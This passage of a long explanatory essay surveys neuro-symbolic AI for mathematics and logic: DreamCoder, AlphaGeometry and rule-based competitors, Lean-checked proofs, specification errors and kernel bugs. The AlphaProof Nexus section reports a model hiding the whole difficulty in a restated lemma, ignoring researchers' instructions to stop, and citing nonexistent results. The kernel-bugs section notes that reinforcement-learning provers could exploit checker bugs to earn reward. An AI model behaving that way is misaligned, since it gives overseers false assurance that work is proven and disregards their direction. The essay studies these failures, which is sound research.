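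DreamCoder builds its own language. It starts with some basic operations and typically 100 to 200 problems, many of them just a few examples of inputs and outputs, and then repeats three phases:

- **Waking.** The network looks at a problem and estimates which operations the solution is likely to contain. The search tries programs in order of estimated probability and runs each one to see whether it reproduces the examples.
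- **Abstraction.** DreamCoder looks for pieces that its solutions have in common. From a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from every number, it extracts the operation "do something to every item" and adds it to its library.
- **Dreaming.** It puts together random programs from the library, uses them to create new problems, solves those, and trains the network on the solutions. Half of the training examples come from these dreams and half from the real problems.

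DreamCoder's dreaming phase shows that a system can generate unlimited training data without axioms that are true of the world. A network trained on invented patients would learn wrong rules about disease as if they were facts. DreamCoder's network only learns which programs tend to go with which data, and the system still uses real examples to check whether a program is right.

Abstraction makes otherwise unreachable programs feasible to find, roughly as an added point does for geometry proofs. Using its learned library, DreamCoder can sort a list of numbers with five function calls. The same program in the original operations takes 32 calls, and finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. On 108 text-editing problems, with ten minutes for each, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Under the more generous conditions of a 2017 competition, it solved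 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of operations for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

The test closest to science used 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from students' revision sheets. DreamCoder began with arithmetic and a few operations on lists, without vectors or forces. After eight rounds it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. Along the way it built vector addition and other basic vector operations, then a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

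This is impressive evidence that a program can extend its own vocabulary, which is part of what Hubert and colleagues mean by theory building. It is much weaker evidence that a program can discover physics. Ellis and colleagues generated the numbers from the laws, so someone had already chosen the relevant quantities and every example obeyed the laws. They also used units in which constants such as the strength of gravity equal 1, so DreamCoder didn't have to estimate them.

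Like many such systems, DreamCoder prefers short programs among those that fit the examples. In the puzzle about points on a circle, it would probably have favoured the doubling rule after five counts, and only the sixth count would have ruled that rule out.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has argued for a similar combination, in which a network narrows the search for a program that solves a new task. In a typical puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one prize-winning system that improved by training a language model on its own attempts at writing programs, without a specially designed programming language. Another had no prior training and looked for the shortest description of the puzzles in front of it.

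One entry that year followed DreamCoder directly and used a large language model to propose programs. According to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), it solved 77.1% of the first set of puzzles, at an estimated $2.56 each, and 26.0% of a harder second set. The drop suggests that the method worked much better when the rules were short, although the language model may also have been better prepared for the older puzzles.

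### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer.

Whether a program can faithfully translate ordinary text into logic is an open question. Statutes, contracts and safety manuals already contain rules, and if a language model could translate them correctly, a symbolic engine could use them without anyone having to discover them. AlphaProof's 80 million translated problems don't settle the question, because its training did not require the translations to be right. The Prussian code also suggests that a text that leaves its own terms undefined may have no single correct translation.

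*Can a program find rules in clean worlds?* A game or puzzle has exact rules, and a player observes the results without error, so one counterexample refutes a hypothesis. Optimists could not ask for better conditions, so if programs fail here, there is little reason to expect them to do better in a laboratory.

*Can a program find rules in noisy data?* Real measurements contain errors, so a failed prediction does not always rule out a theory, and a false theory can fit the data by fitting the errors too. Optimists need a way to weigh a theory's fit against its complexity that usually picks the right theory, even when the data contain errors and nobody has chosen the relevant quantities in advance.

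*Do learned symbols keep their meaning?* AlphaGeometry never had to recognise a midpoint in a photograph. Suppose a network had to work out from photographs who builds lego for a living and who enjoys it, given the rule that people are happy exactly when both are true. If its only feedback was whether it predicted correctly who was happy, it could swap the two concepts and still make correct predictions, because the rule requires both. But it would give wrong answers when asked who the builders were.

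Lenat and Marcus think a strong argument is still valuable when its premises are uncertain, especially if we can see each step and where each premise came from. Sceptics may reply that checking the steps helps little when most of the doubt lies in the premises. It is also easy to combine doubtful premises incorrectly. Kucharski recalls Voltaire's complaint about French courts that added up fractions of proofs, so that eight pieces of hearsay made one full proof, even if all eight repeated the same groundless rumour.

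## What each half contributes

Belle and Marcus think reasoning needs something distinct from the language model. One way to test this is to remove or weaken one half of a hybrid system and see how much the other half can still do. Researchers have now tried this with each half.

### Geometry without a network

In Trinh and colleagues' own tests, AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone solved 14 of the 30 olympiad problems, and adding the language model raised the total to 25. Later work achieved most of that gain without a neural network.

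Three months after AlphaGeometry came out, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran Wu's algebraic method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. It solved 15 of the problems on a laptop, whereas Trinh and colleagues had reported 10. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each. When the method failed, it usually ran out of memory within five minutes. The software could not express four of the problems.

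Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine fail on different problems. When Sinha and colleagues ran both, at least one of them solved 21 problems. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry missed, so those two systems together solved 27.

A more direct test keeps the same kind of engine and changes how the program chooses extra points. Duan and colleagues did this in December 2025 with a solver called HAGeo. Their engine alone solved 15 of the 30 problems. They began with the crudest method, adding points at random, and the program solved 25.

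HAGeo then replaces most of the random choices with a simple test. The program keeps a diagram with coordinates, so it can calculate where a candidate point would fall and favour points that happen to land on an existing line or circle. For example, let H be the point where the altitudes of triangle ABC meet. The midpoint of AH always lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides. The program detects this from the coordinates and may add the midpoint to the diagram. The coincidence is only a hint, and the engine still has to derive every fact in the proof. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems on a 64-core machine without a GPU.

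Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs. Its solution to the first problem of 2020 assumes that three points lie on one line without proving it, so they credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solutions.

| Method | Uses a network? | Hardware | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | No | Laptop | 15 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine alone | No | 64-core machine | 15 |
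| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | No | Laptop | 21 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine with random points | No | 64-core machine | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 4 GPUs and 10,000 processors | 25 (24 without the faulty proof) |
| HAGeo | No | 64-core machine | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, single search | Yes | Google's AI chips | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | Yes | Google's AI chips | 30 |

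Random points did so well partly because the engine had improved. It ran about 24 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and could handle two names for the same point. Nobody paired AlphaGeometry's network with this engine, so the table doesn't show whether the network's points are better than random ones.

Duan and colleagues' comparison on a larger set of 409 problems has the same weakness. AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and HAGeo 64%, but they cut AlphaGeometry's beam size from 512 to 16 to fit it onto their hardware. The two methods that don't use a network had 2,048 attempts per problem.

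The best evidence that the network contributes comes from AlphaGeometry 2. Chervonyi and colleagues report that its engine alone solves 16 of their 50 olympiad problems, while the full system solves 42. The network was useful after little training. After only 250 training steps, one model and the engine solved 27 of the 50, as many as the finished first AlphaGeometry. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports that its model, trained on 100,000 synthetic problems, a thousandth of AlphaGeometry's number, solved 22 of the original 30.

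AlphaGeometry's language model was one way of choosing points, and a rule that needs little computation does as well on most of the 30 problems. This complicates the use of AlphaGeometry as an example of Sutton's bitter lesson. Its network beat the hand-written rules of 2024, better hand-written rules beat the network in 2025, and a larger network with more search slightly outperforms those better rules.

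The network probably matters more on harder problems. Each added point multiplies the number of possible diagrams, and according to *GenesisGeo* (2025), purely symbolic search can become inefficient as that number grows. Even with 8,192 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 93% of the easiest group in the larger set and 9% of the hardest.

### Olympiad problems without an engine

Chervonyi and colleagues also report that two general models, OpenAI's o1 and an early Gemini reasoning model, solved none of their 50 geometry problems.

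At the July 2025 olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems, including the geometry problem, and scored 35 points out of 42. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes both as working in natural language from start to finish. The programmer Willison (2025) noted on his blog that both failed on the sixth problem.

These results are strong evidence against Belle and Marcus's suggestion that a separate solver is "unavoidable", at least for problems a gifted student can solve in a few hours. They are also a large improvement on the 28 points that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored a year earlier.

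Systems that used Lean performed comparably in 2025. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, combines informal reasoning with a Lean prover and a geometry engine, and it also solved five of that year's six problems. A gold-medal score therefore did not require an engine, though a system with one could also achieve it.

In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) became the first AI to earn a perfect score at the maths Olympiad, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system the same week. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned a perfect score, according to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей* (InternetUA, 2026). The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline.

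The same report describes a test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and all four scored 42. Axiom Math also makes software for Lean, so its model may have used a checker.

Several systems now get full marks, so olympiad scores can no longer show whether an engine helps. Olympiads also favour proofs in ordinary language because they have official solutions and experienced graders. Someone has to check a proof of an open problem without either.

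### Lean as a checker for a general model

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which Chaudhuri and colleagues describe in their May 2026 paper, uses Lean mainly as a checker. In the basic version, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives a theorem in Lean and writes a proof. Lean compiles it and returns any errors, and the model revises the proof and tries again. Lean's placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, so the model can outline a proof and fill the gaps later. A finished proof must not contain `sorry`.

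The researchers built three larger versions. One version can call AlphaProof to fill gaps, another keeps a shared pool of partial proofs that other models rank, and the full version does both.

The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Two of the nine were parts of a single problem from 1970. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number patterns.

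Problem 125 shows how the parts work together. One list contains the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and another contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The question, open since 1996, is whether the sums of one number from each list always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far we count. Simple counting doesn't rule this out, because there are more than enough pairs.

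In one run, the language model correctly guessed that the answer is no and wrote an outline. AlphaProof proved three of the outline's four unfinished lemmas but failed on the last, which contained most of the difficulty. The language model assessed this lemma as too large and split it up, starting with the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 are nearly equal. AlphaProof later proved all the remaining pieces.

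Chaudhuri and colleagues then tested which parts were necessary. The basic loop, with no AlphaProof and no shared pool, also solved all nine problems. On two of them, including problem 125, the full version cost between a fifth and a half as much, but on the others it cost about twice as much as the simpler versions. Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

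Lean was the same in all these tests, so the strength of the general model seems to explain most of the difference in results. Chaudhuri and colleagues expect the full version's advantage to shrink further as models improve. However, they ran AlphaProof without the test-time learning that had produced its best results. They also compared the versions only on problems the full version had already solved, so we don't know whether the basic loop would have solved any of the other 344.

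Every version used Lean, so the experiment doesn't measure Lean's own contribution. The failed attempts suggest it was large. The model often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and it kept doing so after the researchers told it not to. It also cited "established" results that did not exist. A tired reader might miss either problem in an ordinary prose proof, but in Lean the gap is still marked `sorry`.

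The closest comparable system that doesn't use Lean is Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent also built on Gemini, which writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it solved 4 open Erdős problems by itself in a study of 700. That is a lower rate than AlphaProof Nexus's 9 out of 353, but the studies used different problems and different versions of Gemini. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that human experts had to evaluate Aletheia's answers. AlphaProof Nexus also needed experts, but mainly to confirm that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

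People can also translate a proof into Lean after it has been written. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that did this for two AI-assisted papers on Erdős problems. One of the papers contains a solution by Aletheia, and the Lean version of that paper is 8,513 lines long. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten open problems from its then unreleased model Astra, with Lean proofs for all ten.

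Aarhus University (2026), where a co-author of the AlphaProof Nexus paper works, describes formal and informal systems as two lines of research, and says the strongest of both now run on the same sort of general language model. By 2026, then, the main difference between them was whether and at what stage they used a checker.

### A small model with a strong engine

Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, gave the engine as much of the work as they could. Their language model has 135 million parameters, slightly fewer than the first AlphaGeometry's, and writes none of the proof. At each step it chooses one of 194 operations and the numbers to use with it, and the engine does the arithmetic exactly. A program with fixed templates then turns the list of operations into a Lean proof, which Lean checks.

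Suppose we want to prove that x² − 4x + 2w² − 4w + 13 is never negative. The model might propose removing the square (x − 2)², and the engine subtracts it, leaving 2w² − 4w + 9. The model next proposes removing 2(w − 1)², which leaves 7. Two squares and a positive number cannot have a negative sum, so the model selects the closing step and the templates write out the proof.

Zhou and Li chose this design because the same small model had failed at writing complete proofs. It got 96% of tokens right on held-out examples, but none of its proofs of 218 test problems passed Lean. In a separate set of 20 problems, each proof contained about 15 numbers, and the model got each one right about 79% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 15 are right about 3% of the time, and one of the 20 proofs passed. Errors in the numbers alone are enough to produce the compounding that d'Avila Garcez warned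 about.

Zhou and Li also tested this calculation by corrupting numbers at random in 2,617 correct proofs. The calculation predicted that 53% of the corrupted versions would pass, and 56% did. This shows that almost every number matters to the proof. It doesn't show that a language model's errors are independent, because the researchers chose each number to corrupt independently of the others.

With the engine and templates, the score rose from 0 to 117 of the 218. All 101 remaining failures occurred at the last step, where the model classifies what is left over. Its input showed the remainder from the previous step. When Zhou and Li supplied the current remainder, the score rose to 191, or 88%, with no change to the model's size.

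DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which has 7 billion parameters, solved 18 of the problems and took about 20 seconds on each, compared with half a second for SCOPE. But DeepSeek's model had to write whole proofs as text, with no engine to do the arithmetic, so the test is better evidence of what the engine contributes than of how the two models compare.

The test also favours SCOPE in other ways. The problems came from the same generators as its training data, and 181 of the 218 ask for a sum of squares, for which SCOPE has purpose-built operations. On a public collection of Lean problems, SCOPE proved 60% of the 3,536 that the researchers could grade. For the test, they kept only problems that a simple rule-based solver had failed to solve. But completing the square is a mechanical procedure taught in schools, so a better hand-written program might choose the steps as well as the network does, as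 HAGeo's rules did for points in geometry.

Software verification provides a less artificial example. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving theorems about seL4, an operating-system kernel verified in the proof assistant Isabelle. An earlier project had trained language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on such theorems and proved fewer than 10% of its test set. The new system used models of similar size or smaller to suggest one step at a time, while Isabelle's tools repaired rejected steps, discarded goals that had counterexamples and tried to finish proofs when the search got stuck. The combination proved up to 77.6% of the theorems, more than Isabelle's main automatic prover did alone.

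Some of that improvement came from better training data, since He and colleagues also recorded the goals that Isabelle showed before each step of the existing proofs. As an example of the weakness of general models, they give a theorem that people had proved in three steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to prove it, even after several rounds of error messages, and used lemmas that did not exist. One theorem is weak evidence, and the later work on Signal's cryptography suggests that general models have improved quickly.

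### What an equal test would need

How much the engine contributes depends mostly on the field. In plane geometry and in SCOPE's inequalities, a limited set of rules covers nearly every step, so the engine can derive most of the proof, and a small network or a simple rule is enough to guide it. Most of mathematics has no such engine, so a general model writes the proof, and Lean checks it and reports errors.

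An engine can also contribute during training. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* notes that the formal provers depended heavily on symbolic verification to generate their training data. OpenAI's and Google's models had no checker during the 2025 olympiad, but they may have learned to reason partly from tasks that programs could check. Wei said that reinforcement learning had mostly concentrated on such tasks. If they did learn this way, their olympiad results still depended partly on those programs.

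None of these studies compares the two approaches with the same model and the same amount of computing. To do that, researchers could take one general model and a set of new research problems, each with a carefully checked Lean statement, and give every method the same total computing for the model and the engine. One copy of the model would work only in ordinary language and check its own proofs. A second would also translate its finished proof into Lean. A third would get Lean's error messages throughout. Experts would grade the prose proofs without knowing which method had produced them, and would count both the correct proofs and the wrong ones that a system presented as correct. Measuring the effect on training would also require two models trained with the same amount of computing, one of which had never learned from a proof checker.

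The results for long proofs would be the most informative. If errors compound as d'Avila Garcez expects, the copy without Lean should fall further behind as proofs get longer. If it kept up even on proofs hundreds of steps long, the argument that reasoning needs a separate engine would be very weak, though mathematicians might still want Lean to check the result.

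## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Any fair test of AI provers needs a correct Lean statement of each problem, which is harder to write than it seems. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not whether that statement is the intended one. The MIT lecture notes call this problem "specification risk". It arises even when there are no observations to get wrong, so it affects pure mathematics as well as medicine and law.

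### Proving something false by accident

Take the claim that some whole number stays the same when we subtract 1 from it. The claim is false, but Lean accepts this proof:

```
theorem unchanged : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, "there is a natural number n such that n − 1 = n". The proof uses 0 for n, and `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides and compare them. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so its library defines 0 − 1 as 0, and the two sides match. If we replace ℕ with ℤ (the integers), 0 − 1 becomes −1 and the proof fails. The kernel correctly accepts the original proof because the theorem is true of Lean's subtraction on natural numbers, though that isn't the subtraction we had in mind.

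A slip in the hypotheses can be worse. The 2020 olympiad inequality that AlphaProof solved concerns numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1. Suppose a translator types d > 1 instead of d > 0. Four numbers greater than 1 cannot add up to 1, so no numbers satisfy the hypotheses. Lean will then accept a proof that the expression in the problem is less than 1, and also a proof that it is more than 1,000.

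Other slips make a true statement false, and these are easier to catch because the false statement can't be proved. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of 3 or more. The statement compiles, but it is false because ℕ includes 0 and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A successful proof rules out slips of this kind, so it is some evidence that the statement is right, but the statement could still be empty or too weak.

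### Reading "checked in Lean"

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones, which had a sign error, did not. Lean is good at catching sign errors, but we can't infer from three withdrawals in a day how many other errors remain in the papers without Lean code.

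A month later the Xena Project, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, listed four questions to ask before accepting a theorem as correct because Lean checked it.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the middle of the paper.

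Even when the code does state the theorem, reading the statement can take a long time. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, so one Lean version of the statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

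Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The author's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

As with AlphaProof's finished proofs, a Lean command lists the axioms the proof uses, including any declared in the file itself.

**Does a second kernel accept the proof?** An independent checker is unlikely to share all of the kernel's bugs.

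The author expects OpenAI's results to pass, but nobody had yet tested them systematically. Artificial Wasteland, a small website, applied the questions to its own 26 Lean files. Its paper *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, and that two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. The most common fault was in the prose, where 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

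The same caution applies to the six papers OpenAI posted in December 2026 against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Readers have to rely on the written argument for the papers' further claim that infinitely many exist.

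### Bugs in the kernel

The question about a second kernel became practical on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug in how it handled certain nested data types. According to Lean's own account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem on 28 July to a short proof of "False", from which anything follows, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

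According to Lean's release notes (2026), an independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But nanoda had recently had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. According to the September notes, the developers had by then also analysed and fixed three soundness problems uncovered by adversarial testing with AI.

A mathematician is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, since it takes a deliberately strange proof. The risk is greater with a model trained by reinforcement learning that earns a reward whenever the kernel accepts its proof. For these cases Lean's manual recommends writing the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A tool named comparator then checks the finished proof against that file. This stops a proof from changing the meaning of the theorem, but it doesn't help if the statement in the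 trusted file is wrong.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move. The accompanying Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, proves that it can. For every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for ever. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called the result "an incredible accomplishment".

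In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, objected to a conclusion that readers might draw from the Lean code. They distinguish two kinds of autoformalisation. In the first, the program starts from a theorem's correct Lean statement and written proof, and must produce a Lean proof that compiles. In the second, it must translate every definition, theorem and proof in a text without changing their meaning. Only the second kind can show that the text is right.

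They illustrate the difference with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong. A program that revises its Lean code until something compiles need not follow the original argument, and must depart from it if the argument is wrong.

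Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in the Navier–Stokes code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, whereas the Lean version needs m + 5 and so proves something weaker. The Lean code also proves a different formula for the bound on the effect of pressure, by a route that avoids a published theorem the paper cites.

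Neither finding casts doubt on the theorem. The Lean proof uses its own versions of the two bounds, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the code shows the theorem to be correct. They make no claim about whether the written proof is right, but they show that Lean has not checked it. Anyone who wants to reuse the bound with m + 4 derivatives has to verify it separately.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly. It could answer that it promised only Lean versions of "the results presented in" its papers, and that these results need not include every intermediate step. How much the gap matters depends on what we want from a proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts theorems that Lean has verified but regards doing so as an appeal to authority. He wants to study a proof until he is convinced himself, which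 requires a correct written argument.

### How hard faithful translation can be

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, where p is a polynomial with integer coefficients. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so r does not exist.

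A Lean translation can compile even when the original definition is meaningless. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has a solution, such as x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. A natural way to write "the smallest n" in Lean is the library function `sInf`, which returns 0 when no such number exists. Then r is 1, and Lean correctly confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

By the theorem, when k is at least 9, no program can determine for every polynomial whether such an n exists. Even a program with an oracle for the halting problem, a device that always correctly reports whether a given program will eventually stop, could not do it. The proof encodes a program as a polynomial p, so that the equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. Deciding whether some n has no solution then means deciding whether the program runs for ever on at least one input, which is harder than deciding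 whether it halts on a single input. Adding more alternations of "for every" and "there is" makes the problem harder still, with no upper limit. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a translator that always either translates faithfully or correctly refuses would have to solve problems harder than any on this scale.

This worst-case result doesn't show how often a translator will fail on ordinary mathematics, where authors rarely define numbers in this way. Human translators face the same limit. A translator can avoid the difficulty by writing "assuming that such an n exists" into the Lean statement, or by admitting that it doesn't know. Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy system must be able to admit when it doesn't know.

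A project at Meta is better evidence about current practice. In spring 2026, Meta's researchers said they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reactions of Lean users. One looked at a book for which the project reported 56% of the target statements done, and could not find a single accurate one. Another found that the results proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. The project had left most of the checks on meaning to other AI systems. These complaints concern particular books and don't give an error rate for the whole project, but they suggest that AI graders can miss the mistakes that AI translators make.

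### From ordinary sentences to logic

Outside mathematics, people usually write their rules in ordinary language. Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, use a language model to turn the whole problem into logical formulas and a symbolic solver to work out the answer. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, count them among the earliest attempts to do this. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model so that it can correct the formulas, while LINC runs the process several times and takes a majority vote.

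Suppose the text reads "Every tenant who keeps a dog must pay a deposit. Ana is a tenant and keeps a dog." The model should write the rule that, for every x, Tenant(x) and KeepsDog(x) imply Deposit(x), and the facts Tenant(Ana) and KeepsDog(Ana). The solver then derives Deposit(Ana). If the model writes OwnsDog(Ana) for the last fact, the solver treats owning and keeping a dog as unrelated and cannot derive Deposit(Ana). If the model instead leaves the dog out of the rule, the solver concludes that every tenant must pay. This error is worse because the deduction is valid and the output gives no sign of the mistake.

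Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, compared several methods using five recent models, most of them small and cheap. Each problem gives some premises and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or, in three of the four test sets, uncertain. These are the average scores:

| Test set | Model reasons in words | Prover gets a translation of the whole problem | Prover checks the model's steps one at a time |
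|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA | 65.0% | 71.5% | 78.8% |

The middle column gives a rough idea of how errors divide between translation and inference. When a sound prover does all the deduction, a wrong answer must come from the translation, unless the prover ran out of time or the answer key is wrong. Such errors came to about 3% on ProofWriter, where a program generated the sentences, and more than 22% on FOLIO, where experts wrote them. On FOLIO, the models did better when they reasoned in words. On ProverQA, which needs chains of six to nine steps, the prover's exact deduction helped more than the translation errors hurt, though both methods made many mistakes.

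Logic-LM scored 83.1% on FOLIO and LINC 78.0%. Canoğlu and Qara explain that one bad clause can ruin the translation of a whole problem. Their own method asks the model for a proof in small steps, has the prover check each step separately and discards any the prover can't verify. If the model's answer was "uncertain", the prover tries again with the verified steps as extra premises. Across all the tests this corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. In those 19 cases the prover derived a conclusion that, according to the answer key, did not follow, presumably because the translation had changed the meaning.

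*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of error more directly. It compares a model alone with the same model plus a solver, then adds checks on the premises that the model may give the solver. On multi-step questions in law and formal mathematics, the solver produced most of the improvement, which reached 35 percentage points. The premise checks mainly led the system to withhold doubtful answers.

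These checks missed many errors. On questions about contracts, the system first required two translations to agree, and a model then compared each fact with the source text. With DeepSeek's model, this comparison removed only a quarter of the wrong answers that had passed the first check. Li and colleagues point out that the model doing the comparison can share the translator's misunderstanding. In their medical tests, a number with the right type and units could still be the wrong one, as last year's blood pressure would be if today's were needed.

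*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of translation error: syntax errors, contradictory premises, and overly broad uses of words such as "all". The prover reports syntax errors itself. To find contradictory premises, the system replaces the conclusion with "False" and checks whether the prover can still prove it, a test that would also catch the slip d > 1 in the olympiad problem. A rule that is too broad, such as "all animals are mammals", may still lead to a valid proof, so the system has a language model check such rules against world knowledge.

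Their system also rewrites an explanation whenever the prover rejects it. With DeepSeek-V3, this raised the share of explanations that passed from 41% to 95% on the easiest of three test sets, and from 7% to 73% on the hardest. Many of the rewrites probably supplied premises that the original left unstated, such as that people in a park are outdoors. But rewriting an explanation until the prover accepts it can also change its meaning. Bastounis and colleagues describe the same weakness in mathematics.

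### Measuring the errors

We can't tell from these figures how often a strong model mistranslates a statement whose meaning everyone agrees on. DeepMind's 60% success rate came from an older translator, whose mistakes did little harm in AlphaProof's training. The 38 OpenAI theorems were mostly unfinished work, and the FOLIO scores come from small models.

In mathematics, researchers could take theorems that already have a Lean version checked by experts, ask a model to translate the ordinary wording into Lean, and compare the result with the checked version. Proving the two equivalent is not enough, because any two theorems imply each other. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes", which a strong prover would certify as equivalent. The comparison should therefore allow only simple rewriting steps, and experts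 should judge the remaining cases.

For laws and medical guidelines, researchers could first ask several experts to apply each rule to a set of concrete cases, and keep only the rules on which the experts agree. They would then run the model's translations of those rules on the same cases and count how many fail to run, how many run but give wrong answers, and how many the model declines to produce. To isolate errors of inference, the researchers could also give the model and the solver a translation written by the experts.

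Suppose a rulebook has 100 such rules. If the model mistranslates one rule in 1,000, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole rulebook is translated correctly is about 90%. If it mistranslates one in 20, we should expect about five wrong rules, and the solver would apply them just as it would the other 95.

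## Whether rules can be found in unfamiliar games

A program that translates a rulebook into logic is given the rules, but someone who opens an unfamiliar video game without instructions has to work them out from what happens on the screen. In 2026 the main test of whether AI systems can do this was ARC-AGI-3, the third set of ARC puzzles and the first made up of games. The best models scored under 1% when it came out in March, and in November one of them scored 100%.

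### Games without instructions

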